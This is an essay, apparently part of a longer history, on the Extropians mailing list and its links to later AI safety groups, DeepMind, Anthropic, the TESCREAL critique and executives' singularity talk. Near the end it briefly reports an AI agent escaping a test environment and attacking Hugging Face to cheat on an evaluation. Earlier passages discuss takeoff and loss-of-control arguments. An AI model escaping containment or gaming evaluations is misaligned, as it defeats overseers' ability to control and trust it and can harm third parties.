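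Bostrom's test case shows why More's distinction is weak. The *Principles* supposedly described attitudes, while the best form of government was a factual question on which extropians could differ. But a person can share all of those attitudes and still conclude that coercion is necessary because they think the danger is great. The list's welcome message also discouraged arguments for socialized medicine, so the list restricted political disagreement more than the *Principles* did.

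The singularity argument has no libertarian premise, and Good wanted the United Nations to control his ultraintelligent machine. Hughes suggested that libertarians liked the idea partly because an inevitable event needs no collective action, and partly because they thought governments were too slow and stupid to avert a catastrophe anyway. In a November 1996 message that Sullivan quoted, Yudkowsky advised people publicizing the singularity to avoid the word "Extropian", because they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

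Apolline Taillandier's *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) gives a broader political reading, based on mostly American sources from the 1960s onward. It finds three accounts of how the posthuman future would come about. In the "Promethean" account, individuals use technology to free themselves from all limits. In the "spontaneous" account, markets organize knowledge that no planner could hold. In the "scalar" account, people rationally add up everyone's interests over very long periods. Taillandier interprets all three as attempts to imagine unprecedented change in terms of postwar liberalism, broadly defined to include both free markets and individual rights. This reading suits the extropians better than the label "libertarian" alone, because it accounts for Bostrom as well as More.

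### The split with the World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association a few months after the exchange with More, for transhumanists of all political views. Hughes surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and found twice as many on the left as conservatives and libertarians combined. Transhumanism evidently did not require extropian politics. But the surveys don't show what subscribers to the Extropians list had believed ten years earlier, and according to Hughes, only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050.

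The libertarians remained conspicuous. In an exchange in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a defender of transhumanist ideas about AI concedes that libertarian ideologues are "frustrating and prevalent" in the movement. Hughes wrote that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board and pushed out the left. He blamed their later dominance on money from the investor Peter Thiel. Hughes was on the losing side and ran an institute that promoted the left-wing alternative, so his account calls for some caution.

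### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to some of these circles, made a more serious political charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to help others, and longtermists consider the far future a moral priority.

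Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that the vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also blamed this vision for the race to build machines with general intelligence. Part of their evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also cited a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less talented people might have more children, among possible threats to humanity. Bostrom thought other developments would make that threat irrelevant long before it had much effect.

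The critics' most damaging evidence came from the Extropians list. In a 1996 message, Bostrom defended blunt language, using as an example the sentence that Black people are "more stupid than whites", which he said he believed. He then used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. In January 2023, after learning that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing posts, he published an apology. He repudiated the message, called it disgusting, and said he had apologized within a day of sending it. But he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, because this was not his field. Many critics concluded that he regretted the wording more than the claim. According to Bostrom, an Oxford University investigation later found that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

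The message is strong evidence of what one of the movement's most important thinkers was willing to write at twenty-three. It is much weaker evidence about the other subscribers, and no evidence about whether machines can become superhuman.

Hughes had already answered the charge of eugenics in 2012. He wrote that almost all transhumanists defend reproductive freedom and consider selective breeding a foolish distraction from genetic therapies that could help everyone. He instead traced the movement to the Marxist geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who he said rejected the authoritarianism of eugenics. Gebru and Torres count voluntary genetic improvement as a second wave of eugenics, so the dispute is partly about what the term means. The charge holds against most transhumanists only if the term includes voluntary improvement, and that definition also covers many parents who screen embryos for disease.

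Critics of the acronym also object to the grouping. In a 2023 essay replying to earlier versions of the thesis, Hughes and Eli Sennesh likened it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored left-wing futurists. Gebru and Torres have good evidence for personal connections, since Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sandberg all posted to the Extropians list and later influenced several of the other movements. Their case for a common creed is weaker. Sandberg hated the "silly meme" that Yudkowsky wanted to spend his life on, Max More expected only a surge rather than a singularity, and Hanson spent years disputing Yudkowsky's account of how AI would develop.

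## What did later AI safety groups and AI companies take from these communities?

Several people who argued on the Extropians list in the 1990s later worked in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. The evidence that the list influenced what they and their acquaintances did later varies a great deal. It is strongest where the same person or organization carried an idea from one group to another. Records of a meeting, a payment or a citation are also good evidence. Similarity between ideas is weak evidence, because people can arrive at the same idea independently.

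| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Singularity Institute became a safety research group | The same organization changed its name | Conclusive |
| Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky developed ideas from the list in later books and blogs | Their own posts and later writings | Strong |
| The institute's conference helped DeepMind find its first large investor | Several accounts of the meeting, and the investment itself | Strong for the money, weak for DeepMind's aims |
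| The institute's worries shaped Anthropic | An investor's testimony, and a founder's recorded doubts | Mixed |
| AI safety forums got their habits from the old lists | Likeness and a few shared members | Weak, except for LessWrong |

### From the lists to institutes and blogs

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a training organization that Ray Kurzweil co-founded, and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) explained that it chose the new name partly because researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but it handed its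 teaching on clear thinking to a separate group and turned to technical research.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where Sandberg joined him. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops arguments from his 1998 comment on Vinge. The comment's example of a machine whose only goal was park benches became one whose only goal is paper clips, and the idea that a mind's intelligence has little to do with its goals became the "orthogonality thesis". His estimate of the danger changed more than his arguments did. In 1998 he thought a machine would end up with unintended values only if people made a serious mistake, but by 2014 he thought they would probably make that mistake unless they worked hard to avoid it. The book also attracted money from Elon Musk, who had praised it. In 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research, including $1.5 million toward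 a center led by Bostrom.

The AI researcher Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate the book's revival of an old fear. Bostrom had discussed the subject with Vinge and other novelists. But a story can lead someone to an argument without being one of its premises, and the bench example works equally well for a reader who has never read science fiction.

Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. They debated fast takeoff there in 2008. That debate is the clearest link between the old list and a later forum, because the two men had argued about the same question on the list ten years earlier. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong, a discussion site that many safety researchers still use.

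### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg knew these circles before he co-founded DeepMind. He argued with Yudkowsky in blog comments in 2008. In October 2009, *ExtroBritannia* (estropico, 2009) announced on the successor to the Extropians list that Legg would give a talk to British transhumanists. The announcement mentions that he had won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize after his doctorate. Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* uses almost the same words, so both probably copied Legg's own biography.

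Most of the talk was about mathematical theories of intelligence, especially work by Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter. About fifty people attended, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009). The last of the 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. This shows that Legg took the transhumanists' money and spoke at their meetings, but not that he read the Extropians list, since somebody else posted the announcement.

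Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both did research. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do practically any mental task a person can. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the August 2010 Singularity Summit, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded it. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists talks by Hassabis, Legg, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, among others.

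Hassabis had prepared a remark for Thiel, who loved chess. He said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times story summarized by Business Insider. Hodson puts Thiel's investment at £1.4 million out of a total of £2 million, which matches the dollar figure at about $1.60 to the pound. The reviewer millicosm, in *Book Review*, citing Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis, adds that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

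Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had a smaller part than Thiel, though the two are often mentioned together. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

DeepMind therefore found an investor through the Summit at a time when few wanted to hear about AGI. Hassabis's ambition to work on AI predated the Summit. In 1997 he had talked of building a program to beat the best human Go player, and a Go teacher who knew him recalled that by twenty he already had a plan for going into AI. Without the Summit, he might have found the money elsewhere, though probably not as soon.

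The result was odd for a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, since he had already come to oppose haste. But Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long.

### Tallinn, Amodei and the bomb

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. Tallinn said the institute was the first group to draw his attention to the problem of making AI friendly (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), which is good evidence of its influence. He also put the probability that people would die in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared safety research to defusing a bomb.

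Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, was also on the call. He thought the bomb comparison assumed far too much, since there might be no bomb, or it might look very different, and trying to defuse it might set it off. He said the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that most likely "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens".

They met again in October 2013, without Tallinn but with Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a disagreement about when developers need to start designing for safety. Yudkowsky wanted them to do so from the start, because he doubted that anyone could add a friendly design to a large finished system. Steinhardt thought developers could add safety later if they did more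 research first.

Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put a vision program that had learned from data inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with that. He became nervous when learned parts were used to choose actions, especially changes to the system itself. Muehlhauser granted that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which was not how anyone would design for safety.

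AI companies took roughly the approach that worried Yudkowsky. They train a general network first and then adjust its behavior, partly by having people compare its answers. An influential 2017 paper on that method had six authors, including Amodei, Legg and Paul Christiano, who had worked on mathematical logic with MIRI. People who had dealt with the institute therefore helped develop the method, but it draws much more on academic machine learning than on *Creating Friendly AI*.

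Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, in a round led by Tallinn, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn had learned of the danger of AI from the Singularity Institute, but he was now funding a company whose co-founder had told him that the institute's whole picture might be wrong. Karnofsky also changed course, and Open Philanthropy, the funder he went on to lead, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

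### What happened to the ideas

Later AI safety groups and AI companies kept the expectation of superhuman minds and the word "takeoff". In 2011, Karnofsky defined a hard takeoff as the overnight development of a superintelligent machine. Tallinn cared less about how many hours a takeoff would last than about whether people would have time to react and correct mistakes, a concern close to Vinge's earlier fear.

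Karnofsky and Tallinn also returned to the old question of whether people could safely consult an advanced AI. Karnofsky imagined one that works like Google Maps. It would calculate and report the results of different actions, and people would decide what to do. Tallinn replied that such an AI is unstable, because somebody could connect it to a very simple second program, such as one that repeatedly queries it for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the AI would be dangerous. But he thought that letting Google Maps drive your car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and he worried more about a person using the AI to seize power.

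That was a poor guess about what people find tempting. By 2026, companies were selling AI agents that act on their own predictions, and customers were buying them. Tallinn's objection has held up better, at least on whether people would keep the machine's advice separate from its actions.

Safety researchers largely dropped the term "singularity". People used it inconsistently, and it is "no longer in much use" among alignment researchers, according to AISafety.info, a site that explains the subject to newcomers. Yudkowsky complains on his website that the term had a much narrower meaning when he co-founded the institute and has since picked up "unsavory connotations". "AGI" partly replaced it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used that term in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002, according to TIME. "AGI" is also hard to define, but it refers to a kind of machine, so people can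 discuss building one without agreeing on what will happen afterwards.

Yudkowsky's branch of these communities reversed its attitude to rapid technological development. In 2000 he opposed bans even on dangerous technologies, but in March 2023 he called in *Time* for a moratorium on further large AI training runs. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025) excerpts a New York Times profile that opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him.

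In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman sees such changes as strategy and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" that makes transhumanism respectable, partly by replacing its optimism with talk of safety. The two movements share people and funders, which gives the argument some support. But it's hard to explain Yudkowsky's change of mind as a way to make a later movement look better. He published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, about ten years before effective altruism had a name, and he has described at length the mistake that changed his views.

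### Kurzweil's much larger audience

Outside these circles, most people learned about the singularity from Kurzweil. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used exponential trends in computing and other technologies to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Vinge thought a superhuman mind would cause the singularity, whereas Kurzweil saw such a mind as one more product of a long acceleration that people would keep up with by merging with their machines.

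An exponential curve grows by the same proportion in every period, so Ray Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity must depend on a choice about how much growth counts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that by then people will be able to "multiply our intelligence many millions fold". Even a single millionfold increase between 2029 and 2045 would take about twenty doublings, one roughly every ten months. If he had chosen a thousandfold increase as the threshold, the same curve would give 2037.

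Yudkowsky says that his kind of singularity has little to do with Moore's law. A self-improving machine could start an intelligence explosion whether chips had been getting faster smoothly or in jumps. But Kurzweil's version had more to attract the public, since it offered graphs, dates and the possibility of a singularity within their lifetimes.

Writing about the singularity also influenced AI companies. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg told TIME that he first put a 50 percent chance on human-level AI by 2028 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the forecast seriously enough to leave his job as a software engineer and start a doctorate. Kurzweil's bestselling work may have influenced DeepMind as much as any mailing list did.

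### The heads of AI companies bring the word back

In June 2025 Sam Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity". He begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", then says that the change so far is much less weird than one would expect. The next day John Clark, apparently the same man who had questioned Hanson on the Extropians list in 1998, forwarded the essay to a much smaller extropian group, where his post had seven recorded views (Clark, 2025).

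Altman and Vinge both used a black hole as a metaphor, but Vinge's describes being outside and unable to see in, while Altman's describes crossing the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can get back out. A traveler who crosses the horizon of a very large black hole should notice nothing unusual at that moment, so the image suits a change that feels ordinary. It also implies that nobody can turn back, which fits poorly with calling the change gentle. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, gave "event horizon" a more definite meaning, the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to reassure people when things would clearly go badly by default.

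A year later the claims were bolder. Hassabis said he expected people to realize in ten years that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In July Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk wrote much the same on X. An agent running on two OpenAI models had just escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

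In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the industry analyst Brian Jackson replies that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, and that OpenAI could shut it down. He thinks a real singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Vinge's 1998 definition requires superhuman intelligence but neither of those conditions. An escape from a test environment doesn't show that an AI has superhuman intelligence, since a fairly ordinary hacker might manage one.

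Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that under Altman's gradual version, each new ability can count as another sign that the singularity has begun. Chislenko said something similar in 1998 when he argued that the singularity had already arrived for most people. Quiroz-Gutierrez also attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress, which sounds more like Vinge. Twenty-eight years after Hanson tried to settle on one meaning, journalists and executives were still mixing several. The executives also have a commercial incentive to describe the singularity as both momentous and gentle.

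### Other origins, and the trouble with famous members

Recent studies of AI safety as a field mostly start their accounts after the Extropians list's best years. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that arose in the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and fears of human extinction, and examines how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The old lists also had forums and forecasts, and Legg had his prize. But plenty of scientific fields have all of these, so the similarity by itself is weak evidence that AI safety took them from the lists.

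Ahmed and colleagues treat these overlapping groups as one community with shared values and methods. The 2013 meeting is a reason for some caution about that view, because Amodei and Yudkowsky both worried about AI but disagreed about whether the central concepts made sense and what sort of system people would build.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities. This freed them from some academic habits, but they may also have lost some of academia's strengths. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, favor defining the field as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, making a hiring program less biased is also AI safety work, and the mailing lists are a much smaller part of the field's history.

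The fear of losing control also has sources independent of the lists. Good was writing about it in 1959. The next year Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, warned that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and come to dominate people. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses his essay to show how old the worry is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to it from academic AI, where they had worked on neural networks for decades and could see for themselves that the networks were improving. According to TIME, both had thought Legg's forecast was crazy but changed their minds in 2023.

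Admirers and critics can both exaggerate the list's importance by starting from its famous members. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews a book by Adam Becker that opens with Yudkowsky, and mentions that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman's 2023 post was more tentative and partly a tease. He credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up AGI, the thing Yudkowsky most wanted to stop, and then wrote that he might someday deserve the peace prize.

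Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky are four of the roughly 2,000 authors in the Extropians list's public archive. Alexander Chislenko, one of the regulars Bostrom praised, died in 2000 and is almost never mentioned in histories of AI safety. Hal Finney, another of those regulars, received the first Bitcoin payment in January 2009. A historian of digital money could read the same archive and conclude that the list had always been about digital money.
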